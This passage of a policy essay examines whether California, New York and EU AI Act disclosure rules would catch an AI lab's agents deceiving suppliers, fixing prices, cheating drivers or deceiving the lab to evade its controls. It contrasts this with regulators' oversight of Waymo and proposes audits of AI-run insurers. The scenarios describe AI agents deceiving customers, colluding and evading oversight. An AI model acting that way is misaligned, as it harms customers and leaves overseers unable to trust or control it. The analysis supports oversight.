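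The public will learn little from California or New York soon. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the state's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first is due a year later. Both reports will describe incidents in aggregate and leave out names.

### Models used internally in the EU

The EU AI Act is broader, but it doesn't expressly say whether it covers models that a lab uses only internally. *Recital 97*, in the Act's introduction, comes closest. It exempts a lab's own model if the lab uses it only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others, and if the use doesn't affect people's rights. A claims agent wouldn't be exempt, because settling claims is essential to selling insurance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise applies the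 Act's duties to models used for such essential processes.

Trading with the lab's own money might pass the test, since it has no customers. But the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that the exemption isn't available for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so a frontier lab's best models would rarely qualify.

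Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, says it is an open question whether the Act covers internal use, but argues that it mostly does. Recitals can help courts interpret the Act but can't override its articles. One article exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo thinks this exemption is narrow and doesn't cover research aimed at making a product. On that reading, it wouldn't cover Claude, which has many other uses, and probably wouldn't cover a specialized biology model that designs drugs for sale.

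Labs with systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. These include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Large-scale cheating might count as serious harm to property, but a lie to one supplier would not.

| What the agents do | California and New York | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Lie to a supplier about a competitor's price | No report | No report |
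| Fix prices with competitors | No report | Probably no report |
| Cheat 200,000 drivers out of $500 each | No report | Possibly a report, for serious harm to property |
| Deceive the lab to get around its controls | Report only if catastrophic risk rises materially | Depends on the harm |

Ordinary commercial deceit therefore falls mostly outside these disclosure laws. It may still be illegal under consumer, insurance or antitrust law, and the company may have to compensate its victims. But enforcement of those laws mostly depends on someone complaining, whereas a disclosure law would require the lab to report the deceit. Lawmakers could cover more of these cases by requiring a lab-run business to report confirmed cases in which its agents deceived customers, with a threshold much lower than $1 billion.

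### What regulators could see of Waymo

Waymo's driverless taxis are much easier for outsiders to watch. On 5 November 2026, three of them entered a construction closure on US Route 101 in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Associated Press article *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a driver filmed a Waymo car trying to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and the video spread widely.

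California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, six days after the cars entered the closure. Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026) reports that the DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. The DMV didn't have to sue, because Waymo needs its permits to operate. It restricted both the commercial and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems.

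Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes involving driverless cars to US federal regulators, who can look for patterns that no single passenger could see. But according to Waymo, the incidents at the construction site involved no collisions or injuries, so crash reports alone would probably have missed them. It mattered more that the cars were on public roads, where other drivers could film them. Even so, the public didn't hear about the DMV's decision until 17 November.

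The cars' behaviour was also easy to judge. A car that drives into a closed lane is plainly in the wrong place, whatever the cause. A letter wrongly refusing an insurance claim can look reasonable, and normally only the driver and the insurer see it.

An insurance regulator could copy some of what worked with Waymo. As a condition of its licence, a lab-run insurer could have to regularly report its figures for refused claims, complaints and decisions later reversed. These could show patterns across many cases, as crash reports do across thousands of journeys. The regulator could also compare the agents' explanations with the photographs and policies in a random sample of files each month. It could pose as a customer to check whether the agents tell the truth about prices and cover before a sale. Claims are harder to test this way, because the regulator would need the power to file fake ones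 without the lab knowing which they were.
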